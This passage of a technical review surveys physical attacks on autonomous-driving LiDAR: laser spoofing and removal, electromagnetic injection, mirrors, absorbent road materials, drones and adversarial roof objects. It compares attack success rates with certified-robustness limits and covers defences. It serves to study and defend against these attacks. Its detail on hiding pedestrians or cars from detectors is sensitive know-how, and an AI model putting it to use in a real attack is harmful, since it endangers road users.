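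The 32-beam VLP-32c recorded even more false points, 9,711, but the attacker had less control over them. The sensor fires two lasers at once, and the attacker's beam is too wide to hit only one of the two receivers. False points therefore come in pairs at the same distance, which rules out most shapes.

### Injection without a laser

In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) injected points with electromagnetic waves. The wiring between a sensor's light detector and its electronics acts as an unintended antenna. A suitable wave induces a voltage there that the electronics cannot distinguish from the signal of a real echo. The waves don't have to pass through the sensor's optics, so the attack affects almost every direction at once and needs no precise aim.

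On a VLP-16, this produced more than 16,500 false points, which formed a circular wall around the sensor. Jin and colleagues call this five times the best laser attack, which they put at 3,000 points for the same rotation speed. That comparison seems out of date. The numbers in both studies fit a sensor that turns ten times a second, and at that speed Sato and colleagues had already injected between 6,100 and 8,000 points by laser. The real advantage is two- to threefold. (A slower sensor fires in more directions per turn, which may explain why *PLA-LiDAR* reported 4,200 points and not 3,000.)

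The wall shows how many points the method can create. To show that they could also control the points' shape, Jin and colleagues ran a separate test in which they injected the outline of a pedestrian into the VLP-16 and another rotating sensor, the RS-16. They judged injection by the number and pattern of the points and did not run a detector on them, so the effect of the 16,500 points on perception was not measured. Those points were also injected into a stationary sensor, as the experiments with moving vehicles, at under 10 km/h, covered only removal.

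### Injection into a moving car's sensor

A roadside laser has to hit a small receiver on the roof of a moving car. *PLA-LiDAR* included a moving test, but the two vehicles drove side by side and someone aimed the laser by hand. In 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues automatically tracked a car as it drove towards their laser at 60 km/h (*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*). The car carried a VLP-32c, and the phantom was a wall at a fixed place on the road. A wall suits this sensor because the two points in each pair can be at the same distance.

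The attack injected between 248 and 1,016 points on average, depending on the car's distance from the wall. The average was highest at 20 to 30 metres, just before the car reached the braking distance of 20 metres. Even that average was only about a tenth of the number injected into a stationary sensor of the same type, mainly because the false points covered 3 to 10 degrees instead of 73. The averages are still 2.5 to 10 times PointCert's ceiling for modifications.

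In a second experiment, Sato and colleagues let the open-source software Autoware drive a small vehicle at 15 km/h. The vehicle stopped in front of the false wall and stayed there for the rest of the attack. Autoware found obstacles in this test by grouping neighbouring points, without a neural network. A certified classifier would not have helped, because the decision to stop did not depend on a class label.

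### The largest number and the number a phantom needs

The table compares the counts on sensors without the newer protective features. The last column shows each count divided by 100, which is PointCert's upper limit on modified points when it uses 400 groups.

| Study | Sensor and setting | Most false points | Control over shape | Multiple of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | VLP-16, indoor bench | 60 reliable, about 100 in all | Limited, exact placement difficult | 0.6 to 1 |
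| Sun and colleagues | VLP-16, stationary | 200 | Chosen positions within 10 degrees | 2 |
| *PLA-LiDAR* | Two commercial sensors | 4,200 | Chosen shapes | 42 |
| Sato and colleagues, sensor comparison | VLP-16, stationary, outdoors | 7,950 | Chosen shapes, with errors of 10 and 35 cm | 80 |
| Sato and colleagues, sensor comparison | VLP-32c, stationary | 9,711 | Only pairs at equal distance | 97 |
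| Jin and colleagues | VLP-16, stationary | Over 16,500 | Circular wall; a pedestrian in a separate test | 165 |
| Sato and colleagues, driving test | VLP-32c at 60 km/h | 248 to 1,016 on average | Flat wall | 2.5 to 10 |

Most of these numbers are maxima, and an attacker does not need that many points to fake a single car. The VLP-16 has beams 2 degrees apart, so the formula from the first section gives about 890 points for the back of a car at 5 metres, 220 at 10 metres and 55 at 20 metres. A phantom pedestrian 0.6 metres wide and 1.7 metres tall needs about 84 points at 10 metres. The familiar figure of 2,000 points for a nearby car comes from a 64-beam sensor. Such a car fills 15 horizontal degrees, in which the VLP-16 measures only 1,200 directions across all its beams.

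By this measure, some accurately shaped phantoms seem to fit within the certificates. The phantom car at 20 metres takes 55 points, and PointGuard can certify at most 86 modifications. But that maximum applies to a cloud of 2,048 points, and a sensor on which 55 points are enough to fake a car also records only 55 points from a real car at that distance.

If an attacker covers a real object of n points with a phantom of the same apparent size, the phantom also needs about n points. PointGuard with 16 points per vote can certify at most about 4% of n, and PointCert with 25 points per group can certify 1% of n for modifications, so the attack exceeds these limits about 23-fold and 100-fold. Distance and sensor make almost no difference, because they change the numbers of real and false points in the same proportion. Only sparse phantoms, such as the 60-point patterns of Cao, Sun and their co-authors,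 come near the limits, and only when the object under attack is nearby and dense.

### What newer sensors prevent

One objection is that these attacks work on old sensors, whereas many newer ones no longer fire in a fixed sequence. Manufacturers made this change to stop sensors on neighbouring cars from interfering with each other, but it also hinders attackers.

Timing randomisation varies when the sensor fires. The attacker's pulse may still produce a point, but the attacker cannot predict its distance. Across five sensors with this feature, Sato and colleagues measured standard deviations of 1.5 to 110 metres in that distance. Pulse fingerprinting gives the sensor's own pulses a recognisable pattern. The Hesai XT32, for instance, sends pulses in pairs and appears to accept only echoes with the right interval between the two.

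Sato and colleagues could not inject a chosen shape into any newer sensor they tested. They could still flood the receiver with pulses, so that some arrived in the window by chance. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the result of such flooding as close to random noise. In the sensor comparison, it produced these numbers of false points:

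| Newer sensor | Protective feature | False points |
|---|---|---|
| Livox Horizon | Timing randomisation | 19,182 |
| Robosense Helios | Timing randomisation | 3,203 |
| Intel Realsense L515 | Timing randomisation | 321 |
| Hesai XT32 | Fingerprinting | 113 |
| Ouster OS1-32 | Timing randomisation | 28 |

The low number for the OS1-32 has a mundane explanation. It works at an unusual wavelength, and the researchers had no laser to match.

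The objection is therefore right about the shape of the injected points but wrong about their number. Certificates limit the number of changed points regardless of their arrangement, so the Horizon's 19,182 random points exceed the published ceilings by as much as well-placed points would. Of the five sensors, only the OS1-32 stays clearly within those ceilings. The XT32's 113 points exceed PointCert's ceiling if they count as modifications, but not if they count as additions.

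Random points can also create phantoms. In the simulations, timing randomisation reduced the average success rate against the KITTI-trained detectors to between 16% and 34%. The results depended heavily on the training data. A version of PointPillars trained on the Lyft driving dataset still detected the phantom in 90% of cases on average, and one trained on nuScenes detected it every time. Cars in nuScenes have few points, which may have trained the network to detect a car from very few points.

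Fingerprinting was even less effective against phantoms. When Sato and colleagues modelled it by keeping only 100 random points of the intended car, the attack's success rate fell by 3% on average.

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirms that shaped injection needs a predictable sensor. Sato and colleagues chose a sensor with a fixed firing sequence for their driving test, and they recommend timing randomisation as an effective defence against synchronised injection. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), which uses shaped false points to mislead a vehicle about its own position, also assumes a known scan pattern. The paper notes as a limitation that the attack would probably be less successful against sensors with randomised timing or pulse signatures.

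Jin and colleagues list the RS-16 as a sensor with timing randomisation, yet it is one of the two sensors into which they injected a pedestrian. Perhaps its timing varies too little to matter, or can be tracked from one pulse to the next. Listing timing randomisation on a data sheet is therefore not enough to show that a sensor resists shaped injection.

Fingerprinting also no longer keeps the number of changed points near 100. In 2025, Sato and colleagues used partial knowledge of the XT32's scan timing to displace or erase 96% of the points in a region 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high. If the sensor's horizontal spacing is about 0.2 degrees, that is roughly 1,500 points, compared with 113 in the first measurements. This was a removal attack and gave no control over shape.

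Manufacturers cannot simply make the fingerprint more complicated. Sending twice as many pulses takes twice the laser power, which can endanger people's eyes, and using power for authentication shortens the sensor's range. The chip in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC* is instead designed to use only the sensor's own echoes by choosing new random parameters that an attacker cannot predict for every shot. If such a sensor let through no more than a few dozen false points per scan, today's certificates would cover that number for nearby objects with thousands of points, but not for a car at 20 metres with 280.

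## Points lost to removal lasers, occlusion and absorbent surfaces

Lasers, occlusion and certain surfaces can all remove points from the cloud. A laser can make the sensor discard a real return or record a false one in its place. An object in front of the target can block the sensor's light. An absorbent or mirror-like surface can send too little light back to the sensor.

Each lost point counts as a deletion under the certificates, provided that no false point appears among the object's remaining points. PointGuard withstands deletion better than any other change, with a ceiling of 84 points for a car with 280. PointCert's ceiling for the same car is 5. But an attacker who wants to hide a car will try to remove nearly all of its points, so a deletion certificate is useful only when an attack or natural cause removes only some of an object's points.

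### Returns that the sensor throws away

LiDAR measures poorly at very close range, so sensors and driving software discard points nearer than a set distance, usually less than a metre. *You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2022) describes a "physical removal attack" that exploits this filter. The attacker's laser produces a false echo within the discarded range. The sensor keeps this stronger echo instead of the real one, and the filter then deletes it, leaving no point in that direction.

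Driving software often discards points from a wider zone than the sensor does, partly to remove reflections from the car's own roof. Turning off the software's filter does not stop the attack, because the sensor's firmware has its own filter, which users usually cannot change. The real points also disappeared when Cao and colleagues set a VLP-16 to dual-return mode, which keeps two echoes per direction. They attributed this to the strength of their false echoes.

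Indoors, the attack reliably removed all points within an angle of about 45 degrees. The VLP-16 measures 80 directions per degree across its 16 beams, so this comes to about 3,600 points. Outdoors, the attack removed fewer points as the laser moved farther away, and fewer by day than at night.

Most of those points do not belong to the object the attacker wants to hide. A traffic cone returned about 120 points at 2 metres, and an attack 6 degrees wide removed them all. Six degrees contain 480 directions, but a certificate for the cone only has to cover the loss of its 120 points. PointGuard cannot certify that many, because its limit for a cloud of 120 points is at most 34 deletions (calculated from its published condition).

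The attack also worked on a slowly moving sensor. As a car approached a cone at 5 km/h, the laser removed all of the cone's points 83.6% of the time and at least 90% of them 92.7% of the time. Partial losses small enough for a certificate to cover were rare and happened when the laser was badly aimed.

Removing every point in a sector is easy to notice because the road and background vanish along with the object. Cao and colleagues propose a check called azimuth-based detection (azimuth is a point's horizontal angle). It recognised every attack in their tests and raised a false alarm on only 0.02% of clean data. The check has no proof, but it does well against these attacks, where the certificates fail.

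### Returns scattered at random

The physical removal attack requires knowing when the sensor will fire in each direction, so randomising the sensor's timing stops it. *WIP*, a 2023 work-in-progress paper by Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, described high-frequency removal, which doesn't require this knowledge. The laser sends pulses more often than the sensor fires, so a false pulse is likely to arrive whenever the sensor is detecting echoes. The pulse arrives at a random moment and therefore appears to come from a random distance, which scatters the object's points along their rays or moves them into the discarded zone.

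The paper compares the two attacks on two older sensors and a newer one with timing randomisation:

| Sensor | Attack | Horizontal angle | False points | Share of directions affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | Physical removal | 85.4° | 6,621 | 96.9% |
| VLP-16 | High-frequency removal | 85.8° | 5,358 | 78.1% |
| VLP-32c | Physical removal | 73.2° | 9,711 | 82.9% |
| VLP-32c | High-frequency removal | 76.0° | 8,778 | 72.2% |
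| Newer sensor | High-frequency removal | 81.7° | 19,182 | 79.9% |

These are counts of false points across the whole angle, not of points lost from one object. Two of them, 9,711 and 19,182, also appear in the previous section as injection counts, because a false point that replaces a real one is both an injection and a removal.

If high-frequency removal affects 78.1% of directions, a single car with 280 points would lose about 219 of them, more than two and a half times PointGuard's ceiling. When Sato and colleagues pointed the attack at a VLP-16 with five real vehicles about 5 metres in front of it, Apollo's version of PointPillars missed all five in 100 consecutive scans.

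Random scattering can also add points inside the car's box. If the false points are spread evenly over 100 metres, about 4% of them, or about nine of the 219, land inside the box around a car 3.9 metres long. The attack then both deletes and adds points. PointGuard's ceiling for such mixed changes is only 11 for this car, because it also has to cover an attacker who adds as many points as they delete.

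Counting deletions and additions separately would be less strict. By the same reasoning as in PointGuard's proof, a perfect classifier could withstand 50 deletions together with up to 9 additions. A certificate could therefore still cover a moderate loss of points when a few stray points are added, but 219 deletions are too many under either count.

### Sensors with fingerprinting

Basic high-frequency removal works poorly on sensors with pulse fingerprinting. In a 2025 study by Sato and colleagues, it removed at most about 20% of the points in the target area on the Hesai AT128 and XT32. Faster pulses match the sensor's pulse interval more often, but firing them continuously overheats and weakens the laser. The researchers therefore developed an adaptive attack that fires faster only while the sensor is scanning the target. The attacker needs to know roughly where the sensor is scanning,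 but not its exact firing sequence.

The adaptive attack removed these shares of points in stationary tests:

| Width of the attacked area | 10° | 20° | 30° | 40° | 50° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT128 | 97% | 100% | 99% | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| XT32 | 97% | 96% | 78% | 58% | 47% | 38% |

At least 95% of the objects in KITTI that are more than 6 metres away fit within an area 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high. The drop at wider angles on the XT32 therefore does little to protect a single car or pedestrian.

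At the 20% rate for the basic attack, a 280-point car would lose about 56 points. That is below PointGuard's ceiling of 84, and the two or so stray points that land in the box would still be tolerable. Fingerprinting can thus reduce a nearly total loss to one that a certificate could in principle cover. The adaptive attack removes this advantage, but it is harder to carry out.

### Removal at road speed

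Sato and colleagues tested both forms of high-frequency removal on a car that drove towards their laser at 10 to 60 km/h. A pedestrian stood beside the lane, 10 metres from the laser. The laser began tracking the car at about 110 metres, and measurements started when the car was 70 metres from the pedestrian.

The table gives the results at 60 km/h. The Horizon has timing randomisation and faced the basic attack, while the AT128 has fingerprinting and faced the adaptive one. The "missed" columns show how often the detector failed to find the pedestrian.

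| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, points removed | Horizon, missed under attack | Horizon, missed without attack | AT128, missed under attack | AT128, missed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 97% | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 97% | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
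| 10–20 m | 93% | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 87% | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

In the Horizon results, the attack hid a pedestrian at distances down to 20 metres, which is the braking distance at this speed, excluding reaction time. Without the attack, the detector found the pedestrian nearly every time at 20 to 60 metres. The researchers estimate that at least 95% of the points have to disappear to fool this detector completely. Higher speed did not make the attack less successful.

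The AT128 results are harder to interpret. Between 20 and 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian half the time with or without the attack, so the attack showed no effect at that distance. Within 10 metres, the detector did better under attack. The clear evidence comes from beyond 40 metres, where the attack made a large difference.

Sato and colleagues attribute the weaker results at 20 metres to missed triggers. The adaptive attack fires only if its receiver has picked up the sensor's laser during that scan, and a distant sensor's beams are sparse enough to miss the receiver. This may be part of the reason, but it fits poorly with the attack doing best at the longest distances. In a stationary test, the attack hid a real car 12 metres away 98% of the time over 15 seconds, and missed triggers seem to explain the few failures.

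In a separate test of how a vehicle responds when the points are gone, the small Autoware vehicle from the previous section drove at 5 km/h towards an inflatable mock car the size of an SUV. It stopped 7 metres short without the attack but hit the mock car when attacked.

These trials took place on a flat, straight private road, and the researchers knew the sensor's height in advance. A person drove the car in the 60 km/h tests, so nobody has shown a self-driving system failing to brake at that speed. The researchers also did only four runs at each speed. Still, they saw no major technical obstacle to using the attack on a public road, and they informed five LiDAR suppliers and eight self-driving companies. They also think the random pattern of points should be easy to recognise, and that a vehicle could respond by slowing down.

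### Half a car behind a van

Occlusion can remove points without a laser. If a parked van hides half of a 280-point car, the car loses 140 points, well above both ceilings. The table compares this with smaller losses. The PointGuard entries assume, as in the earlier section, that 16-point subsamples of a car are as easy to classify as those of ModelNet40 objects, which is probably optimistic. All entries in the table are calculated rather than measured.

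| Part of the car hidden | Points lost | PointGuard, 16 points per vote | PointCert, 11 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5 | Covers at least 73% of cars | Needs a perfect classifier |
| 7% | 20 | Covers about 54% of cars | Not covered |
| 25% | 70 | Needs a nearly perfect classifier | Not covered |
| 50% | 140 | Not covered | Not covered |

With 10,000 subsamples, PointGuard can certify the loss of at most about 30% of a cloud's points, whether the cloud has 280 points or 2,048. Moving closer to the car therefore does not help much, but using more subsamples would. To certify the loss of half the car's points, PointGuard would have to classify about 2.7 million subsamples and give them all the same label.

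Ordinary traffic can hide more than half of an object's points. In the roadside comparison by Cui and colleagues, a parked vehicle hid 78% of a moving car's points. Certificates at today's settings would therefore fail to cover many situations with no attack.

One reason is that the certificates protect against far more than occlusion. A van blocks neighbouring rays, so it removes a connected region such as the car's left half. The certificate has to hold for all of the about 9 × 10⁸² ways to choose 140 points, including every second point or all the points on the wheels.

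Far fewer occlusions are possible. The car's points form a grid of about 26 columns and 11 rows, which contains only 23,166 different rectangles. A computer could remove each rectangle in turn and run the classifier on what is left. If the label never changed, this would prove that no rectangular occlusion in the list can change it, however many points it removes. The check would take little more than twice as many runs as PointGuard. (The rectangle that covers the whole car would have to be left out, and real vans and trees are not exact rectangles.)

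The number of lost points also doesn't show how much harm the loss does. If 140 points disappear at random, the outline of the whole car is still visible at lower resolution, but if they all disappear from one side, only half the car is left. A certificate treats these losses as equal because it must hold for the worst choice of points.

An object that blocks the car can also add points. A board leaning against the car replaces some of the car's points with its own, and any that fall inside the crop count as modifications. PointGuard's ceiling is then 11 points instead of 84.

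A deletion certificate is useful for judging a classifier in advance, but it cannot confirm the label of a cloud that has already lost points. The ceiling of 84 is calculated from the complete cloud, which a car's software does not have during an attack. If 70 of 280 points are missing, the software has only the remaining 210. To prove that the loss did not change the label, it has to prove that adding the 70 points back could not change it. This requires a certificate for additions, and PointGuard's ceiling for additions to a cloud of 210 points is only 8.

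### Dark surfaces and rain

Sometimes the light reaches the object but the echo is too weak to detect. Capraru, Lupu and colleagues, in *Leveraging Adverse Weather for Enhanced LiDAR Spoofing in Autonomous Driving*, use a simple model of the power P that returns from a rough surface:

P ∝ (ρ / z²) × exp(−2αz)

Here ρ is the share of light the surface reflects, z is its distance, and α describes how strongly rain weakens the beam. In dry air α is practically zero, so a surface that reflects a quarter as much light as another drops below the detection limit at half the distance.

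A uniformly dark panel therefore tends to disappear as a whole, because neighbouring points on it produce about equally weak echoes and most of these fall below the limit within a narrow range of distances. A dark car may lose the points on its bodywork but keep those on its number plate and lights. The lost points would again be connected, and would probably make up more than 30%.

Rain has a similar effect because the exponential term makes distant points disappear first. Capraru and colleagues simulated how many points a car returns to the HDL-64E, the sensor used for KITTI. The table shows their results at the far end of each of three distance ranges, with the share of points lost in brackets.

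| Rain | 14 m | 19 m | 24 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 517 | 275 | 175 |
| Light, 5 mm per hour | 512 (1%) | 267 (3%) | 160 (9%) |
| Medium, 15 mm per hour | 503 (3%) | 256 (7%) | 77 (56%) |
| Heavy, 30 mm per hour | 475 (8%) | 136 (51%) | 9 (95%) |

Six of the nine losses are below 10%, so PointGuard covers this kind of deletion best. But the loss in heavy rain at 19 metres exceeds PointGuard's ceiling, and at 24 metres the car has too few points left for one 16-point subsample.

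Whether these losses use up part of the certificate depends on how the clean cloud is defined. The clean cloud is whatever the sensor records without an attack, even in rain, so points lost to rain don't count as deletions. But rain leaves fewer points on the car, which lowers every ceiling. At 19 metres in heavy rain, an attacker has to remove only 136 points to hide the car completely, instead of 275 in dry weather.

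The simulation leaves out wet roads, which have a larger effect on the rest of the scan. A film of water reflects the light away from the sensor, like a mirror. Capraru and colleagues report that heavy rain removes more than 90% of the points on the ground beyond 12 metres. The gaps look like the shadows that solid objects cast in a point cloud.

### A gap in the road that looks like a car

An attacker can make such gaps on purpose. Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible but Detected*, laid three materials on asphalt and measured how many fewer points each returned than the bare road, using five sensors at distances of up to 14 metres. The percentages are averages unless the table gives a distance.

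| Sensor | Mirror sheet | Infrared-blocking film | Infrared-absorbing cloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | 99.8% | 97.5% | 99.5% |
| OS0-64 | 98.3% | 97.2% | Under 10% at most distances |
| OS1-64 | 98.2% | 99.2% at 4 m, 93.3% at 10 m | Under 10% at most distances |
| QT128 | 96.5% | About 100% at 5 to 7 m, often under 50% elsewhere | Under 10% at most distances |
| M1 | 99.0% | 88.5% | Low |

The mirror sheet worked on all five sensors because it redirects light of any wavelength. The cloth worked only on the VLP-16, which the researchers suspect has a less sensitive receiver or a weaker laser than the others. A surface that is invisible to one sensor may therefore be visible to another, and testing only the VLP-16 would have made absorbent cloth look much more dangerous than it is.

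Kobayashi and colleagues used the gap these materials leave in the point cloud to create a phantom car rather than to hide something. Their adversarial shadow attack exploits the labels in KITTI, whose annotators also marked cars that were hidden from the sensor. Of the 28,242 cars in the dataset, 332 have no points at all and 2,820 have ten or fewer. A detector trained on this data can learn to treat an empty patch of a certain shape as a car.

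In simulation, PointPillars reported a car on the empty patch in every scan between 11 and 21 metres. SECOND-IoU, which also divides space into small cells and looks for patterns in them, did so in nearly every scan from 8 to 23 metres. In physical tests, the success rate against PointPillars was up to 100% at 10 metres and 98% at 15 metres. The attack never worked on PointRCNN, because it classifies individual points and a gap contains none.

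These success rates are for detectors trained on KITTI and may not carry over to datasets whose annotators skipped hidden cars. The detectors also ran at their default threshold of 0.1, which lets through many low-confidence detections. Kobayashi and colleagues propose a defence, BBValidator, which stopped every attack in their tests while keeping the detector accurate.

The number of missing points is modest, since a car-sized area of road (1.8 by 3.9 metres, starting 11 metres ahead) returns about 240 points to the KITTI sensor by geometric estimate. But a certificate for a classifier would not apply even if its ceiling were higher, because the lost points belong to the road, not to an object, and a crop of the phantom contains few points or none.

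### What a mirror removes and what it adds

A mirror can also stand upright and hide an object behind it. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) parked a car with a 128-beam sensor 4 metres from a traffic cone and placed a mirror in between. They tried four angles from 0 to 45 degrees, with two runs of about 100 scans each. The cone disappeared from the point cloud at every angle.

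Any board of that size would have hidden the cone, but the sensor would have recorded the board as an obstacle. The mirror hid the cone and left what looked like open road. That difference is important for a car's software, but a deletion certificate for the cone would treat the two cases alike because both remove all of the cone's points.

A mirror can also add points. If the redirected light hits another object and returns the same way, the sensor measures the distance to the mirror plus the distance from the mirror to that object. It then places a point straight ahead, behind the mirror, where there may be nothing. When Yahia and colleagues drove towards a roadside mirror at 8 km/h, such points appeared in every trial. The cluster of points became denser as they enlarged the mirror from 0.18 to 0.6 square metres, and with the largest mirror the cluster resembled a vehicle. Whether a mirror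 deletes points, adds them or does both depends on what it reflects, so nobody can say in advance which certificate applies.

Filters based on the physics of reflection may do better here. *MirrorGuard* (2026) describes one that runs before the detector and uses each point's distance, direction and reflectivity. On city drives past shop fronts and reflective street furniture, the filter removed no points from the area the vehicle drove through, which suggests that it does not readily mistake ordinary reflections for attacks. It still needs separate tests on glass facades and wet roads.

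### Partial and total loss

PointGuard could plausibly cover light rain, a lamp post or thin branch in front of a car, and a removal laser that affects only a few percent of the points. With a nearly perfect classifier, it could also cover basic high-frequency removal against a sensor with fingerprinting. PointCert covers much less. With 25 points per group, it can cover the loss of at most about 2% of the cloud.

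Better classifiers and more subsamples could raise these numbers considerably. The general limit on added and modified points does not apply to deletions, so a certificate for the loss of 50% or even 90% of the points is possible in principle, provided the classifier can recognise objects from the points that remain. Partial loss is therefore a more promising target for certification than added points.

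Removing the last point differs from removing the others, because a car, a pedestrian and an empty road then all produce the same empty cloud, and the classifier can give that cloud only one label. If the label is "car", it is wrong for the pedestrian and the road. The voting methods cannot label an empty cloud, since PointGuard needs at least 16 points for a subsample and PointCert does not count empty groups. In a real system, the classifier would not receive an empty cloud, because a detector that finds no object passes nothing on.

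## Objects placed in the scene

An attacker can also change the scene without interfering with the sensor. A box on a car's roof, a drone hovering above the car or a misshapen traffic cone reflects laser pulses like any other object. The sensor's measurements of these objects are correct, and the error occurs later, in the neural network. Timing randomisation and pulse fingerprinting don't help because there are no false pulses to reject.

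Most object attacks aim to hide a car. *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (Tu, Ren and colleagues, 2020) does this with a specially shaped object on the car's roof, and *Can We Use Arbitrary Objects to Attack LiDAR Perception in Autonomous Driving?* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2021) does it with drones. Other attacks aim to make the detector miss the placed object itself, so that the vehicle drives into it. *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) tries this with reshaped boxes, and *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) extends it to vehicles that also use a camera. A third kind aims to make the detector mistake the object for something else, such as a pedestrian.

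| Study | Aim | Object | Distance | Test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues | Hide a car | Shape on the roof, scaled by 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5 m | All KITTI cars with at least 10 points | Simulated | 32% to 81%, depending on the detector |
| Zhu and colleagues | Hide a car | Small clusters of 4 points above the car | 200 KITTI scans | Simulated | Up to 93% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Hide a car | Two drones | 5 to 30 m | Real, 801 scans | 88.5% |
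| Cao, Xiao and colleagues | Be overlooked | Reshaped cube, 50 or 75 cm | 45 positions and angles | Simulated | 71% (50 cm), 51% (75 cm) |
| Cao, Xiao and colleagues | Be overlooked | Printed version of such an object | Drive-by | Real, 36 scans | 100% |
| Cao, Wang and colleagues | Be overlooked | Traffic cone, bench, toy car | 7 m | Simulated, 100 scenes | 100% (cone, bench), 91% to 97% (toy car) |
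| Cao, Wang and colleagues | Be overlooked | Printed 75 cm cube | Drive-by | Real, LiDAR only, 108 scans | 99% |

These rates use different definitions of success. Zhu and colleagues counted a car as hidden in their simulations if no box near it reached a confidence of 0.7, a high threshold that makes it easier for an attack to count as successful. Cao, Wang and colleagues used a stricter definition, counting an attack as successful only if the camera network and the LiDAR network both missed the object.

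### Hiding a car under a roof object

Tu and colleagues started with a computer model of a sphere and moved its 162 corner points until a detector lost confidence in the car beneath it. They optimised the shape over all the cars in their training data so that a single object would work on any small vehicle. Then they calculated which points KITTI's sensor would record from the object and added those points to real scans.

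The attack's success depended heavily on the detector, even though a separate shape was made for each one. Two versions of PIXOR, which uses a bird's-eye view of the scene, missed 77% and 81% of the cars they had previously detected. PointPillars missed 57.5% and PointRCNN 32%. PointRCNN proposes a box for every point, so a nearby car produces more proposals than one roof object can suppress. The attack on PointRCNN almost never worked on cars close to the sensor and succeeded more often as the car's points became sparser.

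Ordinary cargo has the same effect, but milder. An unmodified couch on the roof hid the car from PIXOR 23% of the time, and a canoe did so 27% of the time. After Tu and colleagues moved the couch's surface by at most 3 cm, the couch hid the car 69% of the time. A separate classifier still recognised the modified couch as a couch about 94% of the time.

Later work raises doubts about the size of the effect. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, tested the roof object on five detectors. On KITTI, Tu and colleagues' method lowered PointPillars' bird's-eye-view average precision by only 12%. A detector that missed more than half its cars would normally lose far more than 12%, although average precision does not directly measure the share of cars hidden. Against the newer detector PV-RCNN, the optimised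 shape did less damage than a plain sphere.

Cheng and colleagues then improved the optimisation and caused losses of 17% to 44%, measured by comparing the boxes in all three dimensions. In scans from a driving simulator, the plain sphere caused losses of 32% to 48% in four of the detectors, and the special shapes did no more harm to three of those four. Some of the harm therefore comes from having any object on the roof, at least for detectors that rarely saw cargo in training. Similarly, Tu and colleagues had found that retraining PIXOR with random roof objects cut the attack's success rate from 77% to 14%.

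The attacks have nevertheless improved. In *Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran four attacks against an undefended PIXOR, using KITTI scans with a car directly ahead. The table shows how many of the cars PIXOR still found.

| Attack | What the attacker places | Cars still found |
|---|---|---|
| Roof object of Tu and colleagues | Specially shaped object | 25.6% |
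| AE-Morpher (2024) | Roof object with a surface better suited to the sensor's sampling | 16.0% |
| Method of Zhu and colleagues | Boards hanging from drones | 14.0% |
| BALiDAR | Ball of 0.4 m radius on the roof | 11.0% |

In BALiDAR, unlike the other attacks, the attacker also tampers with the detector's training data. The detector learns to ignore any car with a ball on its roof, so the ball needs no special shape. A certificate that covers changes to the input gives no useful guarantee here, because the classifier itself is already compromised.

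PIXOR dates from 2018, so these results may not carry over to the detectors in today's vehicles. But researchers still treat the attacks as current. *SoK* (2026), an overview of attacks on self-driving perception, cites both AE-Morpher and the drone attack.

### Hiding a car under two drones

Zhu and colleagues looked for places where any object would confuse the detector, instead of using special shapes. They tried random positions in a 4 × 4 × 1 m region above the target car, kept those that lowered the detector's confidence most, and discarded those that contributed little. The attacker does not need to know how the detector works internally, but must be able to run it many times on similar scans.

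The most sensitive positions were around the edges of the car as seen from above. Zhu and colleagues suggest that extra points there distort the outline the detector uses to recognise a car. One or two positions were enough in more than half of the successful simulated attacks on PIXOR.

The real-world test used two commercial drones and a 64-beam sensor on another car, which approached the target at about 7 km/h. One drone was too small to return points reliably, so it carried a piece of cardboard hung below it. Each drone produced only 3 to 5 points. From directly behind the target, the attack worked in every scan at 20 to 30 m, in 92% at 15 to 20 m and in 82% at 5 to 15 m. The target car itself returned more points as the sensor came closer.

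A drone does not need to hover very precisely. In simulation, shifting the objects by 20 cm reduced the drone method's success rate from 82% to 77% and the roof object's from 77% to 40%. But Zhu and colleagues had scanned the same surroundings beforehand and computed the positions for one detector. An attacker facing an unknown detector would probably do worse.

### Objects that the detector overlooks

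Cao, Xiao and colleagues attacked Apollo, the driving software that the early laser attacks also targeted. Larger objects were harder to hide, as the drop from 71% to 51% in the first table shows. They also printed one of their shapes and drove past it with a 64-beam sensor. Apollo failed to detect it in all 36 scans, but it also failed to detect a plain box of the same size in 6 of 18, so the shape explains only some of the misses.

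The larger cube that Cao, Wang and colleagues printed gives clearer evidence. Apollo detected this reshaped cube in 1 of 108 scans, compared with 84 of 99 for an ordinary 75 cm cube.

The other objects looked almost normal. The attack moved each vertex of the 3D model by at most 2 cm along each axis. These optimised shifts made the networks miss a traffic cone in all 100 scenes, while random shifts of about the same size did so in only 8, so the direction of the shifts matters more than their size. In a driving simulator, a vehicle running Apollo hit the reshaped cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

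Evidence from a real camera and a real LiDAR used together is more limited. Cao, Wang and colleagues had lost access to their test vehicle, so they built the road and cone at 1:6.67 scale. Both networks missed the reshaped cone at 18 of 20 positions but detected the normal cone at 19.

Changing an object's reported label seems harder than hiding the object, but there is little evidence. Cao, Xiao and colleagues started from four simple shapes and tried to get each one reported as any of four other classes. They succeeded 75% of the time, or 12 times out of 16 if they made one attempt per combination.

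### How many points a small object adds

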